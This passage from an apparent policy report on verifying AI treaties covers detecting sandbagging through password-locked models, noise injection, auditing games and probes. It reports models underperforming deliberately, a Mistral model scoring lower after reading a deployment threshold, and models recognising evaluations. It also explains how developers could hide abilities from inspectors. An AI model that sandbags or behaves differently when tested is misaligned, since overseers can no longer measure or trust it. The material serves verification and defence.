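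*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) compares weakening a model for inspection with Volkswagen's deception of emissions inspectors. In 2015, American regulators announced that the company had sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. University researchers had uncovered the discrepancy by measuring exhaust while driving, which they could do because anyone can get hold of a car. An inspector can likewise buy access to a model that is on sale and compare it with the checkpoint, but can't buy access to a model that a company builds only for its own researchers.

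### Where a low score can come from

Apart from a swap of the whole model, which the hash checks described earlier should expose, a capable developer's checkpoint could score misleadingly low for three reasons:

- The developer has weakened the model. It may have trained the model to hide an ability that is still in the weights, or left material out of training so that the model never fully acquired the ability.
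- The developer is withholding something that would make the model strong, such as its best scaffold or the last stage of reinforcement learning.
- The model underperforms of its own accord, perhaps without the developer's knowledge.

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, whether the developer or the model is responsible. Most methods for detecting it look for abilities that are already in the weights. They can't detect the effects of training that hasn't happened yet, so if a developer postpones reinforcement learning until after an inspection, the inspector has to rely on the declared training plan and later inspections.

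Models have underperformed in experiments without being told to. Tice and colleagues told Mistral Large to do its best on math problems, but let it come across a note that the developer would not deploy a model that did too well. Its scores dropped. A developer whose model did this would be as badly informed as the inspector about what the model can do.

### Early detection methods

Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer like much weaker ones unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to restore their full performance without the password. On coding and math problems, fine-tuning on a single good solution often restored most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. When the researchers had no good solutions but could recognize good answers, reinforcement learning still restored most of the performance in many cases.

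Fine-tuning did worse when the example solutions were often wrong, no matter how many examples the researchers used. The researchers also warn that fine-tuning may fail if the model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people writing the examples. An inspector could face this problem with a model that does better research than any inspector can demonstrate.

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), the comparison of elicitation methods mentioned earlier, Hofstätter and colleagues made the ability harder to recover by using circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activity on the hidden task. Steering, which adjusts that activity directly without retraining the model, failed to recover the ability in these models, but fine-tuning still worked.

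Tice and colleagues tried a method that needs no example solutions. They added random noise to a model's weights, a little more each time, and tested the model at every level. Noise should make an honest model worse. In a model that is holding back, it may disrupt the underperformance before it destroys the ability, so the score rises first. They measured this with a ratio:

improvement ratio = best score with noise ÷ score without noise

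On questions about hazardous knowledge, for example, Phi-3-medium had a ratio of 1.05 when it answered normally and 2.58 when the prompt told it to fail. The gap was much smaller for one of the Llama models on the same questions, at 1.07 and 1.18. Across the whole set, a simple classifier that used only the ratio identified the underperforming models with 96% accuracy. But most of them were only following an instruction to fail, and a developer that wanted to deceive an inspector could train the behavior in more thoroughly.

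### The auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested the methods against people trying to defeat them. At the UK AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models and weakened some of them, and a second team had to identify them. The weakened models had learned to imitate a real, smaller model, so their mistakes looked natural. The first team also gave some models harmless quirks that might look suspicious.

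The searchers had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. They then had another 80 hours when they could also fine-tune the models. The table shows how likely they thought each model was to be underperforming.

| Model | What it really was | Suspicion before fine-tuning | Suspicion after |
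|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Weakened on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Weakened only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | An honest small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The searchers classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, they named Cedar as the only model fit to deploy. The rules rewarded confident answers, so the percentages probably overstate the searchers' confidence, but the errors are still large.

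Trying different prompts misled the searchers most, because honest models often improved as much as weakened ones did. The probes correctly flagged Cedar, but the searchers didn't trust the result, partly because double negatives also triggered them. Adding noise would not have shown when a model was holding back either. When the researchers tried it afterward, the average improvement ratio was 1.09 on tasks where a model was holding back and 1.04 on tasks where it wasn't, far too close to tell the two apart.

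Fine-tuning on a single correct answer exposed Cedar. The same method would have raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 points, but the searchers ran out of time to try it. They had trained Oak on other tests, which did not improve its hacking because hacking was the only skill hidden in Oak. An inspector should therefore fine-tune separately for each part of the test battery, because a developer might hide a model's ability to choose experiments but not its ability to code.

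Fine-tuning also raised the scores of some honest models. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 points on difficult science questions, so the searchers remained suspicious of it. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing underperformance is easier than proving it was there, and recommend fine-tuning models before measuring dangerous abilities. This suits a treaty based on capability, because the inspector can get a fairer score without accusing anyone, but sanctions for cheating would need stronger evidence.

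Every test in the game had clear right answers, but a six-day research question may have no known answer for the model to learn from. Reinforcement learning could replace examples if experts can grade the results, but it needs many attempts, and if the model fails every time, there is no success to reinforce. Time would be less of a problem. Four inspectors working for 20 business days would have 640 person-hours, compared with the searchers' 240, although they would spend many of those hours waiting for research tasks to finish.

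### Newer tests and models that recognize them

Some 2026 research looks for signs of deliberate underperformance in a model's answers, which an inspector can do without the weights. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows an idea from psychologists who check whether patients are faking memory loss. Someone who guesses on 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right. A score of 10 or lower would happen by luck less than once in a thousand tries, so a person with that score probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. When told to underperform, the small models in the experiment favored certain answer positions rather than avoiding the correct answers.

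*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) followed this up by shuffling the options, which exposed the habit in one small model. It also warns that a more sophisticated model could imitate an honest model's answer pattern, as Cedar in effect did. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) suggests that coding tasks may be more reliable than multiple-choice questions, which favors the research battery because so much of it is code. It also suggests checking the model's reasoning for plans to underperform. That should work better on a model that decides to hold back than on one trained by its developer to do so, since the trained model doesn't need to think about it.

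As models improve, they seem to find it easier to score deliberately low by a precise amount. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which researchers told models to reach a particular accuracy on a general-knowledge test. The models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more prone to underperform on request. An inspector who holds the weights can at least make sure that the prompt contains no such instruction.

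To underperform only on tests, a model has to detect some difference between a test and ordinary work. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it studied represent such a difference internally. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, a probe identified the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models don't always mention that they have noticed a test, so evaluators who read their reasoning can miss it.

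A model that notices a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews the evidence, which is mixed. In one study, strengthening or weakening a model's awareness of being tested changed its behavior, but the size and direction varied between models. In another, adding or deleting remarks about being tested had little effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Much of this research measures whether models behave safely rather than how capable they are, so it is only indirect evidence about capability scores. Still, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

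*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a paired test in which a model gets the same harmless questions twice, once plainly and once with a note calling them part of a dangerous-capability evaluation. Since the questions are identical, a model that does worse with the note is reacting to the note. Equal scores are less informative, because the model may have recognized both versions as tests. An inspector could make the plain version more convincing by using tasks that the company's engineers had recently given the model in their own work.

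### Removing an ability from training

A developer can also keep an ability from forming. The Chinese company Moonshot measured the effect of this when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's hacking ability had risen steadily during post-training, although nobody was deliberately training it to hack. The ability came from security-related material in the general training data and from security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

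Moonshot had a legitimate reason to curb its new Kimi model's hacking ability. It was about to publish the weights, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them, and AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company did not want an open model to advance the state of the art in hacking. A checkpoint trained without the curbs solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting software flaws, while the released model solved 81%.

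Much of the ability therefore survived. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, K3, had solved 33.3%. The version without the cuts scored 57 points higher than K3, and the cuts removed only about a sixth of that gain. The model's general coding skill probably accounts for much of what remained. AI research also depends heavily on coding, so a developer would probably struggle to remove a model's research ability and still have a good coding product to sell.

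Uneven abilities can also arise without anyone intending them. NIST reports that in a British and American evaluation, K3 reached on average step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models reached 28.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's weaker result fits a US official's allegation that Moonshot trained it on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. Fable has strong safeguards against hacking, so its outputs would contain few examples to learn from. The allegation is unproven, but it shows how the source of a model's training data could leave a gap that looks deliberate.

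A developer could have equally good reasons to limit research ability. Anthropic did this with Fable 5, which it sells to the public. An inspector who tested only the limited version would learn little about what Anthropic's own researchers use. Moonshot could make its comparison because it also had a checkpoint trained without the cuts. An agreement should entitle inspectors to test any such checkpoint.

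### Comparing the score with other evidence

The rules of the auditing game barred the searchers from comparing the five models with one another or identifying the public models they came from. A treaty inspector with a verified chain of checkpoints would have much more evidence.

An inspector can compare a checkpoint's capabilities with the computing power the developer declared. If a run used as much as the leading models did but produced a much weaker model, the inspector should ask why. The cause may be innocent, since training runs can fail because of bad data, faulty hardware or a design that didn't work. A genuine failure leaves traces such as crash logs, restarts and a loss curve that flattened early. The developer would also probably abandon the model or try again, so failure is a less plausible explanation if its staff start using the model every day. Size alone can mislead, as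 it did with Yew. The searchers thought Yew was deliberately underperforming because it was large but had a small model's abilities. It was actually a small model with extra layers that did nothing.

The inspector can also use pretraining loss to estimate how well a checkpoint should score on research evaluations. Training a model to hide its research ability probably has little effect on how well it predicts ordinary text, so a checkpoint with very low loss and poor research scores deserves attention. Light post-training would produce the same pattern without any attempt to hide ability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and an inspector relying only on this check would have wrongly suspected OpenAI. To tell these cases apart, the inspector could give the same additional post-training to the checkpoint and to a reference model with similar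 loss that is known not to have been weakened. If the checkpoint improves far more than the reference, it may have been trained to hide its ability. The inspector could also measure loss separately on AI research papers and on other technical writing, since an unusually large difference would suggest that the developer had filtered research material out of the training data.

Neighboring checkpoints share nearly all their training, so a sudden fall in one skill stands out, but detecting it takes many tasks. Suppose a checkpoint's true success rate falls from 90.5% to 81%, as in the Kimi comparison. If each checkpoint attempts 100 independent tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 4.9 points, so chance alone could plausibly produce a 9.5-point drop. With 400 tasks, the standard deviation is about 2.4 points, and chance becomes a very unlikely explanation.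 The engineering part of the sample battery has only 42 runs and would probably miss a fall of this size.

A real fall can still be accidental, because training on one skill sometimes damages another. In the auditing game, adding quirks to Baobab and Maple unintentionally lowered their scores on the hacking challenges by around ten points, about the same drop that Moonshot's deliberate cuts caused in Kimi. The developer should be able to trace an accidental fall to a cause in the training record, such as a new batch of data or a round of safety training. A fall that appears only in checkpoints the developer expected inspectors to test would be harder to explain.

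The inspector can best approximate a road test by comparing the declared checkpoint with the version that the company's staff use. Once an unannounced hash check has identified the staff version, the inspector runs the same tasks on both. A gap in scores doesn't prove that the declared checkpoint was weakened, because the staff may have a newer checkpoint or a copy fine-tuned on the company's own code. In either case, the company should be able to show when it made the staff version and what training it added, and the inspector should use that version's score from then on. If the weights are identical but employees get far better results than the inspector did, the likely cause is the scaffold or the inspector's elicitation.

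Interviews and documents can help explain a gap. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed et al., 2024) proposes inspections of AI developers that include interviews, audits of documents and training transcripts, and possibly code reviews. It also suggests regular in-person interviews, because a determined government could stop employees from contacting inspectors themselves. An engineer who gives a model week-long experiments to run will have trouble explaining why it fails at short ones during an inspection. A developer could limit the risk of exposure by telling few employees about the strong version, but a small group can't use the model to automate much of the company's research.

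### When the search finds nothing

A search that finds nothing should reassure the inspector more if such searches usually catch weakened checkpoints. Suppose the inspector initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the developer has weakened a checkpoint. If the search catches 70% of weakened checkpoints and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 8%. If it catches only 30% and wrongly flags the same share of honest ones, the chance falls only to about 16%. Nobody knows the real rates. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models, including those from a practice round, and one team of searchers are too few to estimate them.

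A careful search makes some kinds of cheating unlikely. Fine-tuning on a correct answer to the same kind of task restored full performance in both weakened models in the main game. If an inspector does this for each kind of task and the score barely changes, the developer probably hasn't used the kind of simple lock researchers have studied. But both models came from the same Llama model, and Taylor and colleagues caution that such locks may be easier to undo than underperformance that a model reasons its way into. Their rules also barred the first team from training models specifically to defeat the probes, a rule that a government would not follow.

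Even a perfect search of the weights would describe the checkpoint only as it was on the day of the inspection. The developer could add the missing training a month later, so inspectors need to repeat the search after every new stage of training. Their report should also state how much fine-tuning they tried. If a checkpoint is still weak after 10,000 GPU-hours of additional training, the developer would probably have to use more than that to turn it into an automated researcher, unless the developer knows a better method than the inspectors.

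## Reasoning from test results to the purpose of the run

Suppose the inspector has verified the checkpoint, run the battery and found no sign of weakening. The inspector's government still wants to know whether the developer means to replace its researchers, and the inspector can't read that directly from any score. A score can make one explanation more probable. How much more depends on how often a developer that means to replace its researchers would produce such a score, compared with a developer that only wants to sell a product.

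### How far one result should move the inspector

The inspector starts with a probability that the run is aimed at AI research automation, based on things like the declared plan, the size of the run and intelligence reports. In this calculation, "automation runs" include those meant to produce a system for both research and sale, and all other runs count as commercial. Take a starting probability of 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule then gives

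odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is the share of automation runs that would produce the result, divided by the share of commercial runs that would. If 95% of automation runs and 80% of commercial runs would pass a test of research ability, the ratio for a pass is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19. The odds rise to 1.19 to 9, which is a probability of about 12%.

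| Result | Automation runs | Commercial runs | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 12% |
| Skewed capability profile | 50% | 10% | 5 | 36% |
| Fail, if all checkpoints are honest | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 3% |
| Fail, if some developers weaken checkpoints | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 14% |

All of these shares are invented, since nobody has inspected enough runs to measure them, but the calculation still shows which ones matter. A pass is weak evidence of an automation run because most strong commercial models would pass too. A skewed profile (unusual strength at research and weakness at what customers want) would be much stronger evidence if it were really five times as common among automation runs as among other runs.

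The two rows for a fail lead to opposite conclusions. If developers don't weaken their checkpoints, a fail makes an automation run less likely. If weakening makes 30% of automation runs fail, a fail makes an automation run slightly more likely, and a pass lowers the probability slightly, to about 9%. At 20%, both kinds of run fail equally often and the test gives no information. The inspector therefore needs an estimate of how often developers cheat successfully to interpret a fail. Commercial developers might also weaken their checkpoints if a high score brought legal burdens, which would push the likelihood ratio back toward 1.

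Inspectors would do better to report the likelihood ratio than a final probability, because governments will start with different levels of suspicion. A skewed profile with a ratio of 5 raises a trusting government's suspicion from 2% to 9% and a suspicious government's from 40% to 77%, so the two could agree about the evidence and still disagree about whether to act.

Additional tests add less evidence than the first, because a model that passes one such test will probably pass the next whatever its purpose. If the results were independent given the kind of run, the inspector could multiply their likelihood ratios, and 13 passes at 1.19 each would raise the probability from 10% to about 50%. Since they aren't independent, most of the 13 passes would repeat the same information, and the probability would rise less.

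### Why commercial models are good at research

Models that are good in one field are usually good in others. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compared 77 base models from 21 families on benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then another that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on.

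The leading component was roughly an average of all the benchmarks and accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. A second component, which emphasized mathematics and coding, and a third, which mostly reflected programming, brought the total to about 97%. Models trained specifically on code fitted the same pattern. Ruan and colleagues could also predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from simple benchmarks and weaker models alone, and programming ability contributed most to that prediction. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a 2026 paper on what benchmarks measure, reports that this approach predicts performance better than the usual formulas based on computing power and model size.

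The 80% figure probably overstates the problem for an inspector. The models ranged from small to large, so general strength was bound to account for most of the variation, as age would in the test scores of children aged five to fifteen. An inspector compares a checkpoint with other frontier models, which differ less in overall strength, so differences in profile should account for more of the variation.

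Benchmark results still overlap heavily in newer data. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 across pairs of 17 benchmarks, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 that their rankings are unrelated. The median is 0.79 for pairs from the same category and only slightly lower, 0.68, for pairs from different categories. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch's 2025 analysis of the scores behind its capability index, found that the general component accounted for about half the variation.

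That analysis also offers two explanations for the general component. One is that models have a single deep ability, so any improvement makes them better at everything. The other is that the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but the difference matters to an inspector. If there is a single deep ability, a developer couldn't build a research specialist, and an inspector could never infer the developer's purpose from scores. If each skill takes separate work, a model's strengths reflect what its developer chose to work on.

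Epoch leans slightly toward separate abilities because its analysis found a weaker component, which it nicknamed "Claudiness". Models that score high on it are good at working as agents and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Claude models, and the bottom five, including GPT-5, were all from OpenAI. The component was only borderline significant, but it matches Anthropic's known focus on coding agents.

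Coding agents are both a major commercial product and the main tool of AI research, so it is hard for an inspector to infer a run's purpose from coding results. Anthropic's research on Claude Code, its coding product, covers about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Anthropic's engineers use the same family of models to build the next one, and Tom's Hardware reports that a typical engineer there now merges eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025.

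Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4, which was on general sale, roughly tripled the code's speed, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview had sped it up about 52 times. A developer selling only coding agents would also want this skill, because customers pay for faster code. The illustrative 80% pass rate for commercial runs may therefore be too low for the engineering part of the battery. It is probably too high for the open research questions, which no current commercial model is known to pass.

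### Looking for an uneven profile

Even so, a developer that wanted only an automated researcher would have little reason to give it a pleasant manner, dozens of languages or skill at describing photographs, and could tolerate a model too expensive to sell. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialized model can get a low capability index despite being very capable in its field. An inspector should therefore look at how far each score differs from the one expected given the model's overall ability.

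The formula behind the index gives a checkpoint's expected score on a test from its overall ability and the test's difficulty and steepness. Suppose a checkpoint has an overall ability of 160, and a test of research engineering has a difficulty of 155 and a steepness of 0.1. The expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)), or about 62%. If the checkpoint scores 80%, it performs on that test like a model with an ability of about 169. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that 9-point gap puts its research engineering nearly eight months ahead of its overall ability.

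In Lee's results, the math and software engineering scores of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were all within four points of each model's overall score. A nine-point lead in research engineering would stand out, particularly if the checkpoint also scored poorly on languages and images. The inspector would need several tests of each kind, because one unusual score could easily be due to noise or to a test that happens to suit the model.

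But commercial models can have skewed profiles too. In 2025, an inspector who treated strong agentic performance and weak vision as the sign of a research system would have flagged several commercially available Claude models. If 25% of commercial runs had a skewed profile instead of 10%, the likelihood ratio would fall from 5 to 2, and the probability that the run was for research would rise only to 18%.

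Models meant for both research and sale weaken the evidence further, because they need commercial skills as well. Suppose 70% of automation runs have both aims, and 15% of those show a skewed profile, compared with 50% of the pure research runs. Then about 26% of all automation runs show the skew, and finding it raises the probability that a run is for automation from 10% to only 22%.

A developer that expected this test could also train a research system in the areas where it would otherwise score poorly. InstructGPT showed that a base model can learn to follow instructions with little extra training, and a research system could acquire a polished manner the same way. Moonshot's experience with hacking suggests that hiding a strength is harder. A cheating developer would therefore probably find it easier to make a research system look like a good all-round assistant than like a bad researcher,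 so a balanced profile is only weak evidence of a commercial purpose.

### Skill with a company's own tools

Customers don't need a model to know one company's internal job scheduler, code libraries and dataset names. If a checkpoint works fluently with these without seeing documentation, the developer has probably trained it to work in-house.

To test this, the inspector could give the checkpoint a set of tasks that use the company's tools and a matching set that uses invented tools of similar difficulty, first without documentation and then with full documentation for both. A large lead on the real tools that disappears when documentation is provided would point to prior training. The inspector could also compare the checkpoint's loss on the company's private code with its loss on similar private code from elsewhere. A checkpoint trained on the company's code would predict that code unusually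 well.

Either test could establish that the developer expected its own staff to use the model. A commercial developer may expect that too, since its engineers want a good assistant, so familiarity with internal tools is weak evidence of whether the model was meant to assist staff or automate their work. Unfamiliarity is even weaker evidence, because the developer can put the manuals in the scaffold. It would be more useful to find that the model is familiar with tools no human uses, such as an interface through which agents assign work to other agents and approve the results. Inspectors could test for this only if they knew that such an interface existed.

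### Traces that fine-tuning leaves inside a model

An inspector who has the weights can also look for signs of training that don't appear in scores. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject changes its internal activity even when it processes text about other subjects. They studied 33 test models that they or other researchers had fine-tuned from seven underlying models of 1 billion to 32 billion weights. The subjects ranged from false facts about baking to risky financial advice.

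The researchers run the original model and the fine-tuned one on 10,000 random samples of ordinary text and record the activity in a middle layer at each of the first five tokens. They subtract the original model's activity from the fine-tuned model's and average the difference over all the samples. The text is unrelated to the fine-tuning, so anything specific to individual samples should mostly cancel out, leaving a constant bias that the fine-tuning introduced.

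The researchers then interpret the bias in two ways. One is to translate the bias into the words it most resembles. For the model trained on financial advice, these included "stocks", "options" and "investments". The other is to amplify the bias and add it to the fine-tuned model's activity while the model answers everyday requests, which makes it write text resembling its training data. Given a harmless writing task, the financial model began to produce advice to triple the risk.

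To check that they weren't just seeing what they expected, Minder and colleagues gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had been trained for. Compared with agents that could only chat with the models, it did more than twice as well at identifying the broad aim and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

The method requires a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning. Outsiders rarely have one, but a treaty inspector with a verified chain of checkpoints would. The inspector could compare the checkpoints before and after each stage of post-training. If a stage trained the model to run the company's experiments, words such as "ablation" or "learning rate" might appear in the difference. The trusted cluster could run the comparison and output only a list of words, although that list would reveal something about the developer's methods.

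The traces are likely to be fainter in a frontier model. The researchers think the traces are a form of overfitting, because all the training samples shared a subject. Mixing ordinary pretraining data into the fine-tuning removed most of the bias, though in some cases the models then learned the intended material less well. Frontier post-training already mixes many kinds of task, so the traces may be faint even if the developer doesn't try to hide them, and a developer that wanted to hide them could mix in pretraining data.

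Even a clear trace would need interpreting. Commercial coding agents also train on machine-learning code, so finding "learning rate" would be weak evidence. The names of internal tools would be stronger evidence, but they would also be ambiguous because staff may use those tools with an assistant. The technique seems most useful for checking a declaration. If the developer says that a stage of training taught customer service and the words in the difference are about scheduling GPU jobs, the inspector has caught a false statement, which is better evidence of a hidden purpose than the training itself.

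### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, is the most detailed public study so far of what a company's models do for its own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

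METR's list of what it saw, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also includes measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning and forecasts for a future model. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. The study was thus almost the reverse of a checkpoint inspection, in which inspectors test a model and may learn little about the company.

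METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A rate nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old one would not have surprised it, and not everyone on the team agreed with the main conclusion. The published evidence is mostly Anthropic's version of the capability index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

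When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. Unreleased models also affected the result. Mowshowitz says the scores of internal models made it hard to argue that Mythos had brought a single jump and that progress was otherwise no faster than before, as one could from public models alone. Inspectors who see only a company's released models could likewise mistake faster progress for a single jump.

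METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried many more ideas.

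In informal polls, employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) tries to reconcile this estimate with only a doubling of overall progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and hasn't seen the unredacted version.

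She argues that progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall rate of progress, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments stays on its old path, labor has to speed up by the square of the speedup in methods. She uses a range of 2 to 3 for the speedup in methods to allow for uncertainty, so labor has to speed up by 4 to 9 times. She then raises this to about 10 because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

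That is close to the employees' answer, but the agreement depends on the acceleration being twofold. If it were 1.4-fold, the same reasoning would imply that labor had sped up only about threefold before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, and the poll result would look much too high. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubts that progress on tasks a computer can check carries over to research judgment. METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks for much the same reason.

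METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". In terms of the three hypotheses, people were still directing the research in October 2026. The inspector cares about this distinction, which METR could draw by asking the researchers and looking at their records. A checkpoint test could have shown that a model was able to run experiments, but not who was choosing them or when most employees got the model. METR's team could see that date in the company's data.

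Evidence such as company logs could have a much higher likelihood ratio than a test score. Suppose that, according to the logs, AI agents launched most of the experiments without human approval, and that inspectors would find this in 60% of automation projects but only 5% of commercial ones. The ratio is 12, which raises the probability of an automation project from 10% to 57%. The ratio would have to be lower to account for the possibility that a hostile developer forged the logs.

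### The evidence Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact anything in the report that wasn't already public, and METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but couldn't describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. According to Cotra, the redactions also cover the reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. Readers therefore have to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

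Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's explanation is credible, and it points to a problem for a treaty. Even if an inspectorate showed its evidence only to governments, one of them would be the rival that Anthropic, or its own government, least wants to accelerate.

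Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. A developer under inspection by a rival state would have more reason to withhold information than Anthropic, which had invited METR in.

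Even so, METR learned enough to disagree publicly with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, found it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early warning threshold.

### Measuring how much of the research AI leads

AI companies could begin to routinely report some of what METR pieced together. On September 17, 2026, Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that AI companies track how they allocate compute, how much of their research AI performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. The document includes Anthropic's current figures and describes a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organizations, with access comparable to that of Anthropic's internal risk teams.

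The measure of AI's share in research is the most relevant to a run's purpose. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, distinguishes work on which AI "collaborates" with people from work that AI "leads". AI leads when it makes the more consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that, by Anthropic's count, Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development.

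A single figure of 26% could come from a company that uses its own product heavily or from one on the way to automating its research. A series of such figures would be more useful. If the share rose from 26% to 80% within a year while the company reassigned its researchers, an inspector would have good evidence of automation, whatever the company had originally planned. The classification is the weak point, because a developer could have an employee approve each of the AI's decisions with one click and report the work as collaboration. Inspectors would have to sample the approvals and check how often people rejected or changed the AI's proposals and how long they took to decide.

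Compute allocation is harder to disguise. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, and inspectors can count chips and compare them with the declared work. For a treaty, the most useful figure would be how a developer divides its compute between serving customers and running agents in-house. Two developers could have identical final checkpoints even if one used 80% of its inference chips to serve paying customers and the other used 80% to run its own agents. A month of verified records of chip use would probably distinguish them, although no test of the checkpoints could.

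The accounts would be least informative about a company with a large business, because its in-house research fleet might be enormous and still use a small share of the chips. Inspectors would need the absolute number of chip-hours as well as the percentage. They would also need to sample what the in-house agents were doing, since some might be testing the product or answering support requests. Anthropic's decision to drop METR's compute check suggests that even a company that recommends this measure may hesitate to let outsiders verify it.

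## Whether capability or intent should trigger treaty obligations

An inspector can learn more about a run's purpose from company records than from test scores, but even both together may not settle the question. Negotiators can make a treaty depend less on knowing the purpose through their choice of trigger, the fact that makes a developer's obligations begin. Under a capability trigger, obligations begin when a model's measured ability passes a stated level, whatever the developer wants the model for. Under an intent trigger, they begin when a developer sets out to automate AI research. Under a use trigger, they begin when a company lets AI systems run its research with little or no human direction. Running research this way takes chips and leaves logs, while a plan to do so may exist only in a few people's heads, so a workable rule about intent will probably end up as a rule about use.

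### The case for capability

Inspectors can measure capability, though imperfectly. A score earned without cheating is a lower bound on a model's ability, so a model that scores well above the treaty's threshold is almost certainly capable enough to be covered. A capability trigger will therefore mostly err by missing models that it should cover. Judgments about intent can miss dangerous projects too, but they can also wrongly implicate harmless ones, and a false accusation could lead to sabotage of a harmless project.

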